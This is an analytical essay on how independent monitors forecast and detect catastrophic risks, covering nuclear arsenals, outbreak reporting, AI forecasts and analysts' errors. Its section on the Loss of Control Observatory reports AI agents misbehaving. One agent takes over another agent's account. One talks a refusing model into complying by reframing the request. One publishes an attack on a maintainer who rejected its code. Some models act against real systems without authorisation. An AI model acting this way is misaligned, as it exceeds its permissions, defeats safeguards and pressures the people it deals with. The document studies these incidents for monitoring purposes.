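Skill on ordinary questions is still some evidence of skill on catastrophic risks, but ordinary questions usually have precedents to start from. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk were unsure how to set a base rate for an event as rare as nuclear catastrophe. The median probability they gave for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among nuclear experts.

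A monitor can partly avoid the problem by forecasting the steps that lead to a catastrophe. By 2030 everyone will know whether China has invaded Taiwan, and the answers to many such questions will show who forecasts well. They will not show whether an invasion doubles the risk of nuclear catastrophe, which the monitor also has to estimate.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated how large language models might affect epidemics. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Researchers can test whether a model has that ability, but can't readily test the forecast that it would increase the risk fivefold.

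The Belfer Center summary of a later article on the nuclear study presents forecasting as a complement to formal models, scenarios and wargames, each of which has its own limitations. An engineer's study of how an early-warning system fails may reveal more about that route to war than adding a hundred forecasters would.

### Forecasts by language models

Language models now produce such forecasts too. In September 2026 the institute behind the nuclear study launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). It reports the median of four leading models' probability estimates for various disasters. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares the launch figures with the medians from a panel of human experts who answered similar questions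 in May and June.

| By the end of | AI-caused catastrophe, models | AI-caused catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, models | Any catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models therefore gave higher risk estimates than the experts, especially over the longer term. Their estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Assuming unusually fast AI progress over the next six months raised every model's estimate for 2030, by a median factor of 1.42.

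The case for listening to AI systems rests on their record elsewhere. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting ability in July 2026. The test takes some of its questions from public data, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. The institute noted that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them.

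Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gave this weakness more weight, objecting that the human baseline came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an obvious interest in the answer, but teamwork and updating did help people in the original tournament. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) raised a separate problem with the market questions. Forecasters on the benchmark receive the current market price, and none of the 527 tested by August had beaten it by more than chance could explain. A system can therefore do well by staying close to human traders' estimates.

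Whatever the outcome of that dispute, parity on ordinary questions no more qualifies the models to forecast catastrophes than it qualified the superforecasters. The four models are also less independent of one another than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic made all of them, and they were trained on much of the same public writing, including other people's estimates of AI risk, so they may share an error that taking the median cannot remove. The two companies are also among the most likely sources of that risk. Nobody has shown that this biases the forecasts, but a monitor that relied on them would depend on the firms it was supposed to watch.

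### Cheaper analysis for everyone

The dashboard's great advantage is its low cost. The 110 nuclear experts spent more than 1,300 hours giving their opinions at a single point in time. A small non-profit can afford to rerun models on the same questions whenever the news changes, across dozens of dates and levels of severity.

*Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (Kruus, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) predicts the same change in intelligence analysis as a whole. It reports a preliminary uplift study, a small test of how much AI improves people's performance at a task, and concludes that models are on track to automate strategic analysis that people used to do. The models would combine satellite pictures, phone-location traces, social media and documents in one system that a user can question. The study cannot show how far costs will fall, but the direction is clear. Work that once needed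 a large staff of readers and regional specialists may soon need only a few people to set the questions and check the answers.

Checking AI-written assessments could become more work than producing them. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that such assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. A monitor with three employees could use AI to publish far more than its staff can verify.

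Cheap analysis also does not favour outsiders in particular. Kruus and colleagues address their recommendations to states that want to remain competitive with one another. A state can run the same models as an independent monitor on everything the monitor can buy, as well as on intercepts and classified satellite images, and it can afford more computing power. As analysis gets cheaper, the differences between states and monitors will lie more in what data they can obtain and whom their analysis serves. If governments follow the advice, they will first use the new tools in the national rivalries that an independent monitor is supposed to stay out of.

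## Track records of independent monitors

The findings of independent monitors are the best evidence on whether outsiders can work out for themselves where to look, which the forecasting tournament did not test. A finding is stronger evidence if somebody with better access later confirmed it. That has happened several times with missiles and outbreaks, but much less with AI.

### Warheads, centrifuges and silos

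The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, estimates the arsenals of all nine nuclear-armed states. Its analysts collect official statements, budget documents and declassified files. They also count launchers, submarines and bombers in commercial satellite images, and multiply each count by the number of warheads that type probably carries.

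The US government has given outsiders two good chances to check this method. In February 2009 the FAS analyst Hans Kristensen and his co-author Robert Norris estimated the American military stockpile at about 5,200 warheads. The government later disclosed that it had held 5,113 that September, less than 2% below the estimate. In 2024 it disclosed a stockpile of 3,748 for the previous September, and FAS had estimated 3,708. These close matches are weaker evidence for the estimates of other arsenals, because the United States publishes far more about its forces than Russia, China or North Korea. FAS's figures for China are close to the Pentagon's, but FAS analysts read the Pentagon's reports, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

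In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building a nuclear fuel plant near Natanz. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a small American research group, bought commercial satellite pictures of the area, which showed very large halls being built underground. In December they published the pictures and concluded that the site was probably for enriching uranium in gas centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003 and found a pilot centrifuge plant and halls designed for more than 50,000 machines. American intelligence agencies already knew about the site, but the outside groups were the first to tell the public.

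In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, China, using images from the satellite firm Planet. A month later Kristensen and his FAS colleague Matt Korda reported a second field near Hami, and in August a researcher at a US Air Force institute described a third. The sites had dome-shaped shelters about three kilometres apart, like those at a known Chinese missile training area. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the sites were a wind farm. Only 14 shelters were standing at Hami, and FAS inferred a total of about 110 silos from the outline of the grid.

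The US military command in charge of nuclear weapons responded that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along, and the Pentagon's annual report on China described all three fields that November. The outside analysts had counted about 300 silos, but this did not show how many missiles were in them, since silos can be empty. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos.

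Open Nuclear Network, which took part in the survey of nuclear experts, focuses more on crises than on stockpiles. Its *Mission* sets out four steps: monitoring early signs of nuclear risk, forecasting how threats may develop, analysing the information for decision-makers, and engaging with the countries involved. Open Nuclear Network reasons that hostile governments distrust intelligence from one side of a conflict and have less time to check it as the conflict escalates. Its analysts in Vienna therefore produce unclassified assessments that both sides can use as a basis for talks. They started with the Korean Peninsula and now also cover the Euro-Atlantic and Trans-Pacific regions.

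Open Nuclear Network delivers its assessments directly or through an Advisory Council of former senior military and foreign policy officials. It describes itself as non-aligned and has a code of ethics for its analysts. A private briefing may be the only way to reach a general during a crisis, but outsiders can check little of what is said in one. FAS's record is easier to judge because its estimates are public and a government occasionally releases the true number.

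### Outbreak reports and the duty to verify them

ProMED published an early warning about SARS, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, long before its post about Wuhan. On 10 February 2003 it carried a query from an American doctor, Stephen Cunnion, who asked whether anybody knew more about a rumour from an internet chat room that an epidemic in Guangzhou was killing people and closing hospitals. The next day China reported 305 cases of pneumonia and five deaths in the surrounding province.

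The Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian government system that scans the news, picked up a sign of the SARS outbreak before ProMED did. In November 2002, when the system worked mainly in English and French, it found a Chinese-language report of unusual respiratory illness. A volunteer's question on ProMED's public mailing list later made the outbreak widely known.

At the time, the International Health Regulations required governments to notify WHO of only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments rewrote the rules in 2005, partly because of SARS. Article 9 now allows WHO to consider reports from any source, as long as it consults the state concerned and tries to verify them before acting. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to send a first reply. According to WHO, more than 60% of initial outbreak reports come from unofficial sources.

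WHO used these powers in the Wuhan outbreak. On 31 December 2019, its open-source monitoring platform picked up ProMED's post, and its China office separately found a notice from the city's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January. They provided it on 3 January, later than the rules allow, and faced no penalty for the delay.

This division of labour suits a small monitor. ProMED, which has had serious funding troubles, can publish a rumour, label it unverified and leave WHO to question the government, so ProMED needs no legal right to enter a hospital. But WHO depends on the government for the answer, as in the Irkutsk case.

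### Measuring AI from outside

No international body has a comparable duty to verify claims about AI, so outside findings are harder to confirm. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, avoids part of this problem by measuring physical inputs, such as chips, data centres and the computation developers use to train models. For many models, it estimates training computation as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

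Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure Meta published. This check is possible only because Meta disclosed all three numbers. When a company discloses none of them, Epoch has to work from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training, and usually nobody outside the company can tell how accurate the estimate is.

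Epoch's trend estimates have been influential. In 2022 its researchers reported that the computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which experts nominated by 30 countries helped oversee, relied on Epoch's data for several trends. Its forecasts have been less stable. In 2022 Epoch's researchers expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026, but two years later they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Epoch also drew criticism for disclosing late that OpenAI had paid for one of its mathematics tests.

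### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, built a prototype observatory that searches conversations users post online for evidence that AI systems are disobeying them, which computation figures cannot show. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or users intend. Laboratory tests had already produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the tests were artificial and that a model might act differently if it recognised one.

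The prototype searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model then discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to contain clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and a mundane explanation had to be less plausible. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event.

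| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first filter | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related" because many involved only disobedience or only concealment. Most were minor: 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In one case, an agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, a coding assistant asked a second model to transcribe a video. The second model refused, then complied when the assistant presented the request as help for people with hearing impairments.

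The incident that scored 8 is one of the best documented. An agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh published his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which did not include anything like this. Few of the other incidents are as well confirmed. Some rest on a single screenshot, which a user could have faked.

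The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' consensus at 0.77, the best result among nine models. This is reassuring about posts like those 52, but the full set was 3,500 times larger and contained very few real incidents. If the model wrongly scored just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts at 5 or more, it would produce about 367 false reports, or two-fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low. Many of the posts Claude scored were also about Claude.

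Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. More discussion of scheming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But companies released several new agents during those months, and wider use of agents would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes because they do not know how many times a model could have schemed but did not. They also note that many people never report incidents, that employees may be unable to share them, and that X overrepresents technology professionals.

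They are similarly careful about attributing motive. An agent that deletes a customer's files may be pursuing a goal of its own or may have misunderstood an instruction, and the most damaging incidents were often the hardest to classify. The observatory found no catastrophic scheming, but it did find many incidents missed by the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories.

The observatory continued after the prototype. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and its total for the year reached 1,664, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The headline gives the near-doubling from June to July, but the prototype had counted 319 incidents in the month to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, July's count was no higher than late winter's, and June's was unusually low.

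Organisations with access to non-public information reported the most serious cases of that summer, in which advanced models broke through their limits and acted against real systems without authorisation. These organisations were Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, discusses several of these incidents. IST's contribution was to rate them level 2 on its own severity scale.

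This fits the conclusions of *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which draws on 14 interviews with specialists in AI, security and open-source investigation. It concludes that open-source monitoring is worth building now and ranks collecting user transcripts among the most promising methods. But it finds that open sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold much of the most revealing data. Tommy Shaffer Shane, one of the observatory's designers, advised on the study, so its praise for the observatory is not independent.

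The British government's AI Security Institute funded the prototype. This gives the observatory some distance from the AI companies and a likely reader in government, but it also means a state paid for the leading outside monitor of AI behaviour.

### Sentinel

Sentinel covers every kind of global catastrophic risk and concentrates on dangers that could escalate within days or weeks. Its five part-time forecasters together cost about $85,000 a year and accept less than the market rate because they believe in the work. In a funding appeal, Sentinel put its total budget at about $300,000 a year. By then it had raised $700,000 of the $1.6 million it wanted for expansion. *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, an entry in the Reletter newsletter directory, lists 108 issues of Sentinel's weekly brief. Sentinel was still publishing forecasts in October 2026, when it assessed a death in Irkutsk.

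The team's software sorts the news and also scans posts on X and Reddit. The forecasters look for specific developments, such as new uses of autonomous drones or reports of chatbot users losing touch with reality, whereas Epoch follows long-run trends. Sentinel says that about half of its forecasters lean left and half lean right, and believes this makes its warnings more credible to conservative readers. This is a sensible way to seek sociological legitimacy, though political balance within a small team does not show how people in Jakarta or Lagos see its work.

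Sentinel reports a Brier score of 0.1777. That beats the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but it is hard to say how large the margin should be, because that depends on the questions. If each question had a true chance of 23%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.177 on average, and nobody could expect to do better. If the true chance was 2%, the same score would be very poor, because a forecaster who always answered 2% would average about 0.02. If plague kills fewer than 1,000 people worldwide in the year after the Irkutsk forecast, the forecasters' 0.7% will score 0.00005, and a few hundred questions like it would make any team's average look excellent.

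The team acknowledges the problem. It does not choose its questions by difficulty, and it suggests comparing its score with the forecasting site Metaculus's score on AI questions, or with the scores of individual members of Samotsvety, the group from which it recruited several forecasters. Neither comparison would be fair if the questions were different, so a better test would be for the team to publish its questions before its answers and let a rival group forecast them too.

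Sentinel's estimate of its own impact is even harder to interpret. With full funding, it expects to avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range from 0.4 to 11. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the central estimate is a reduction of 0.035 percentage points in the chance of an existential catastrophe. For comparison, Sentinel imagines a world with $20 billion to prevent a 10% risk, or $20 million per basis point. Sentinel would cost less than $500,000 per basis point on its central estimate, and about $3.7 million even at the pessimistic end.

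Any such estimate multiplies several guesses, including how likely a fast-moving catastrophe is, whether the forecasters would notice it before others, whether anybody would act on their warning and whether the action would work. If all four were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16. No future event will confirm or refute the estimate, because nobody could observe a fall of 0.035 points in the risk. Sentinel concedes that the estimate may be too optimistic because Sentinel made it itself, but says that in another sense it is too low because it leaves out the value of the information to readers.

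The estimate also assumes full funding, and the full plan includes acting on warnings as well as issuing them. The model for this is VaccinateCA, a volunteer project that told Californians where to find unused Covid-19 vaccine. Sentinel wanted to build an alert system that records what volunteers can do, hire a head of emergency response and keep $100,000 ready to spend within 24 hours. It had scaled this work back for lack of money. Fast action by volunteers could save lives, but analysts would find it harder to announce that an alarm was false once their colleagues had spent money and mobilised volunteers in response.

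### Who listened

Policymakers seldom describe in public how they treat warnings from outsiders. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others came from companies and civil society groups. The interviews began in late 2019, before the pandemic, and continued through 2020.

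The interviewees already believed that existing arrangements were inadequate. A UN specialist in health security said in early 2020 that if a crisis struck the next day, it would be too late. Another expert, speaking in late 2019, feared that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with homeland security after September 2001. Several interviewees placed more hope in bodies outside government than in reform within it. This is encouraging for independent monitors, although some interviewees worked for such bodies.

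Officials' attention was harder to get than their agreement. One interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who have no time for anything but the next problem. Another explained that when a health ministry asks for money to prepare for emergencies, the treasury asks what preparedness means and what return it brings. A monitor that sends such officials a 1% probability hasn't told them what to fund or by when.

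The name of the subject can also put people off. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and seemed "too far out" to them, and so preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped to be able to mention the subject to a four-star general within three to five years without looking like a "doomsday prepper". However, Nathan and Hyams suggest that softer terms that persuade officials may do less to build the public support that larger reforms need.

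Personal contact and timing mattered a great deal. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on research into the ethics of one such risk. By this account, the member neither understood the subject nor cared about it. Another interviewee said that outsiders could rarely make a difference once political positions had hardened. The interviewees were describing their own influence, and the researchers found them through trusted contacts and then through those people's contacts. The researchers do not claim that the 16 interviews represent policymakers in general, and they did not test how officials respond to a particular forecast or report.

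The documented cases suggest that outside findings have the most effect when an official body already has the job of checking them. The IAEA could ask to visit Natanz, and WHO could ask China about Wuhan. The silo fields, by contrast, received quick attention because they supported what American commanders were already telling Congress about China. A monitor can stay out of national rivalries but cannot stop governments from using its work in them. Some of the analysts who found the silos favoured arms control, but officials could just as easily use the pictures to argue for more weapons.

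The Ebola epidemic of 2014 shows how an official body can disregard a well-placed outsider. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was treating patients in Guinea and had better information from the wards than almost anyone. On 31 March it called the disease's spread unprecedented. A WHO spokesman replied the next day that the outbreak was still relatively small. In June the charity warned that the epidemic was out of control. Only WHO could declare an international emergency, and it did not do so until 8 August, by which time more than 900 people had died. The eventual toll exceeded 11,000. An expert panel that WHO commissioned later called the delay unjustifiable.

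Even a confirmed warning may produce little action. WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, a month after ProMED's post. The independent panel that reviewed the response called February a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen. Earlier detection would have helped only governments that were prepared to use the extra time.

### Counting the misses

A list of a monitor's discoveries is a poor guide to its reliability because it leaves out the ordinary cases, as does a list of a state service's notorious failures. Anyone who judged the Iranian exiles who revealed Natanz by that discovery alone would trust them too much. In 2015 they announced another secret enrichment site, near Tehran, but Jeffrey Lewis found that their photograph of its supposed blast door came from an Iranian company's website.

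Outbreak reporting has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a service publishes 1,000 alerts about unexplained illness, two of which turn out to be the start of a pandemic. It can truthfully claim to have warned of both. A reader who acted on every alert would have been wrong 998 times, which may be acceptable if acting means calling a hospital but not if it means closing a border. The value of a correct warning also depends on who else was watching. Several disease-tracking services flagged the Wuhan cluster within about a day of one another, so removing any one of them might have made little difference.

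Misses are harder to find than false alarms. Work on the Yumen silos began in 2020, and anyone could have bought pictures of it for months before Eveleth and Lewis looked in the right place. The delay is known only because they eventually looked there. A fourth silo field that nobody has noticed would not be counted as a miss in any monitor's track record.

Private warnings to officials usually leave no public trace, whether they work or are ignored. If Open Nuclear Network briefed two governments during a crisis and both stepped back, the public would see a crisis that ended peacefully, as most do. Its donors could reasonably ask to see the dated briefings and any replies, but the officials might have replied only because they expected nobody else to read their replies.

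## Errors by independent analysts and rules for publication

Some mistakes by independent analysts are well documented because rival analysts publicly criticized the work in detail. Their accounts show how an error starts, how quickly others catch it, and how minor the consequences may be for the person who made it.

### Three thousand warheads

Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown University, spent three years with his students studying the tunnels that protect China's missiles. Twenty students translated 1.5 million Chinese characters, according to VOA. They also used commercial satellite pictures, blogs, military journals and a fictional television drama, according to Politico's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft*. In 2011 Karber argued that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, about ten times the usual estimate. He based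 this on the scale of the tunnels, about 3,000 miles, and on China's growing missile force.

A large tunnel network is weak evidence of a large nuclear arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) replied to Karber that a country afraid of attack might well dig 3,000 miles of tunnel to protect a small force. It cited a US plan from the late 1970s to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that an enemy would not know which to hit.

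A better test is how much nuclear material China had made. *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen, 2011) compared the amount needed for 3,000 modern warheads with estimates of China's stock.

| Material | Needed for 3,000 warheads | China's estimated stock | Warheads that stock could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 9–12 tons | 1.8 tons | 450–600 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 45–75 tons | 16 tons | 640–1,060 |

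Such warheads need both materials, and there was only enough plutonium for about 600. Governments also keep some material in reserve and need missiles or aircraft to carry the weapons. Kristensen estimated the actual arsenal at about 240. He also checked a valley near Kunming that the students had identified as a base for long-range missiles, apparently based on a post on a Chinese web forum. When he laid an image of the launcher over the satellite picture, he found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it.

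Karber had supported his numbers with what his slides called Chinese statements. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists went to libraries in Hong Kong and California to find out where these came from. Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber’s Sources*, and Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), reconstructed the probable chain:

1. In 1986 Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer, estimated in a British journal that China had made about 1,230 warheads.
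2. In 1995 *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine hostile to the Communist Party, printed a higher total and a strikingly similar breakdown by type of weapon. Both articles gave strategic missiles a 34% share.
3. A mathematics professor summarised the magazine article on an internet discussion board, where an anonymous user added an inaccurate list of Chinese nuclear plants.
4. Chinese bloggers later asked whether the numbers were true, and Karber cited the bloggers.

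The numbers probably came from a guess one American had made 25 years earlier, though they appeared to have several Chinese sources. Over time, people came to believe that the numbers were from a leaked Chinese military document.

Critics responded quickly but did little to limit the story. Lewis writes that Kulacki had explained the problem to The Washington Post's reporter before the newspaper ran its article in late November, and that it then declined to print letters from either of them. Karber changed his slides in December, but Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, found that the new version still labelled a figure of 2,350 warheads as Chinese data from 1995, although the blog post it cited named the Hong Kong magazine in its first sentence. Kulacki offered to check the students' material with them. Karber argued in his defence that nobody in arms control knew the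 true number either.

The study circulated among senior Pentagon officials and led to a congressional hearing. An unnamed Defense Department strategist, quoted in *China's Nuke Arsenal May Be Bigger Than We Thought* (2011), said officials were checking the estimates against classified information. In January 2013, more than a year after the rebuttals, President Obama signed a law ordering the military to report on its ability to "neutralize" the tunnels, according to Asian Defence News' *New U.S. Law Seeks Answers On Chinese Nuke Tunnels* (2013). The study had drawn attention to the tunnels, but the law does not prove that Congress believed the warhead figure, because the tunnels were real.

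Karber remained influential after the error. In early 2015 Senator James Inhofe's office asked him to confirm that some photographs showed Russian forces in Ukraine. He did, and Inhofe presented them in the Senate. RFE/RL's *Fake Photos?* reports that two of them appeared to show Russian convoys in Georgia in 2008. Karber said that Senate staff had mixed two packets of pictures and that he had assumed they were asking about the genuine ones.

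*Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) reports that the Pentagon put China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads in mid-2024, about a fifth of what Karber had thought possible 13 years earlier. Kristensen was right about the arsenal of 2011 but too confident about its future. He had concluded from a 2009 American intelligence judgement that no vast expansion was in sight, but the Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

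### North Korea's undeclared bases

A sound report can also produce a false story. In CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* (12 November 2018), Joseph Bermudez, Victor Cha and Lisa Collins reported locating 13 of an estimated 20 missile bases that North Korea had never declared. Press reports and defectors had named more than 65 sites, but the three analysts rejected most of them, partly because the sources had been repeating one another. They described one base, Sakkanmol, in detail and warned that some of their information might prove incomplete or incorrect.

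On the same day, The New York Times reported that the satellite images suggested a "great deception" by North Korea, then negotiating with President Trump. Leon Sigal, a former member of the newspaper's editorial board, replied within a day in 38 North's *The New York Times’ Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018). He pointed out that North Korea had not signed any agreement to stop deploying missiles, that American intelligence had long known of the bases, and that the analysts had seen only minor changes at Sakkanmol since 2011. The report's pictures were taken on 29 March, more than two months before Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore, so they could not show what North Korea had done after the meeting. The Nation's *How ‘The New York Times’ Deceived the Public on North Korea* credits a Korean news outlet with noticing the date that night.

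Cha and the think tank shared the blame with the newspaper. Cha had told its reporter that work at the bases was continuing, and the think tank had written that the closure of one launch site "obscures the military threat" from the others. The Times stood by its story. Senator Edward Markey cited the findings as a reason not to hold a second summit, while Trump, as quoted in The Hill's *Trump* (2018), called the story "Fake News" and said there was nothing new in it. The think tank had accurately located 13 bases, but that work suffered from its association with the inaccurate headline.

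InDepthNews concluded that analysts who give a reporter an exclusive should choose one who shares their commitment to informing the public. That is sensible but hard to guarantee. A more reliable safeguard would have been for the analysts to state at the top of their report that every picture predated the summit and none showed a broken promise.

### The wrong man in Boston

On 15 April 2013 two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon, and users of the discussion site Reddit began searching spectators' photographs for the bombers. Three days later the FBI released pictures of two suspects. Some users thought one of the suspects looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. During the night somebody falsely claimed on Twitter that the police had named him over their radio, and thousands of people, including journalists, passed the claim on. Reporters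 telephoned his family repeatedly before dawn, and the family took down the web page they were using to look for him because of abuse.

The police ended the rumour within hours by identifying the real suspects, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. On 23 April members of a university rowing team found Tripathi's body in the water in Providence, Rhode Island. He had probably died before the bombing. A Reddit manager apologised publicly, but the people who had spread the name, many of them anonymous, faced almost no consequences. The New York Post put two other innocent men on its front page that week, but they could sue its publisher, and the newspaper settled with them in 2014.

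PolicyEd's *How Open-Source Information Is Changing Intelligence* presents the political scientist Amy Zegart's view that a thin line separates the wisdom of crowds from the danger of mobs. A crowd is wise only while its members judge separately. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, the chance stays at 60%, although the agreement looks just as impressive. Reddit users copied one another in a single night, and the sources behind the claim about Chinese warheads copied one another over 25 years.

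Zegart, in *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, adds that outsiders have no compulsory training or quality control and that nobody gets fired for a mistake. She also worries that even correct findings, once everyone can see what a rival has done, can put leaders under pressure to respond and make it harder for them to back down. She does not want amateurs to stop. Her Foreign Affairs article *Spies Like Us* opens with volunteers who helped the police identify people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, and she credits outsiders with finding the Chinese missile silos. She proposes that the organisations doing this work agree on ethical norms and quality standards.

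### How state errors get corrected

Governments correct their errors more slowly than independent analysts do. American agencies took almost four years to abandon the missile gap. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have 818 warheads by 1994, which Kristensen notes never happened. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports about Iraq in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion. In each case, the people best able to spot the mistake could not see the evidence, whereas anyone could look up the sources in Karber's footnotes.

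Errors by state services are easier to investigate. Investigators in the Iraq inquiries could read drafts, question analysts and establish who had known what. Nobody could compel Karber, The New York Times or a Reddit user to explain anything. But investigations don't always lead to penalties, and Zegart's remark that nobody gets fired applies to some state analysts too. The Washington Post reported in 2005 that two Army analysts who had helped to misjudge Iraq's aluminium tubes had received performance awards in each of the previous three years.

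When an independent monitor briefs officials in private, rivals cannot see its errors, just as they cannot see an intelligence agency's, but no inquiry can demand the monitor's files.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a careful monitor will raise many false alarms about rare events. Suppose that 1 signal in 1,000 is real, and that a monitor catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 signals, 100 are real and the monitor catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 that are not. The chance that any one alarm is true is therefore

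(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%.

Many people expect a figure nearer 95%, because they confuse the share of real events that set off an alarm with the share of alarms that come from real events. The table shows how different improvements change the result.

| Change to the monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
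| It catches every real signal | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| A second, independent check as good as the first | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching the last few real signals barely helps, while a second check greatly improves the result but misses five more events. The second check has to be independent, though. If half the false alarms come from a source that misleads both reviewers, about 505 false alarms survive the second check and only 15% of the remaining alarms are true. For example, a second analyst who had read the same Chinese blogs would have added little to Karber's study.

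An alarm that is true 9% of the time can still be worth acting on. There are about ten false alarms for each true one, so acting on all of them is worthwhile if responding to a true alarm prevents more than about ten times the harm that responding to a false one causes. Asking a laboratory to run another test easily meets this condition for most dangers, but publicly accusing a government may not.

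### Codes and analytic standards

State intelligence services use official phrases to tell readers how likely a judgement is to be true. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) ties each phrase to a range of probability, and British analysts use a similar scale called the probability yardstick.

| ICD 203 | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to 5% |
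| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

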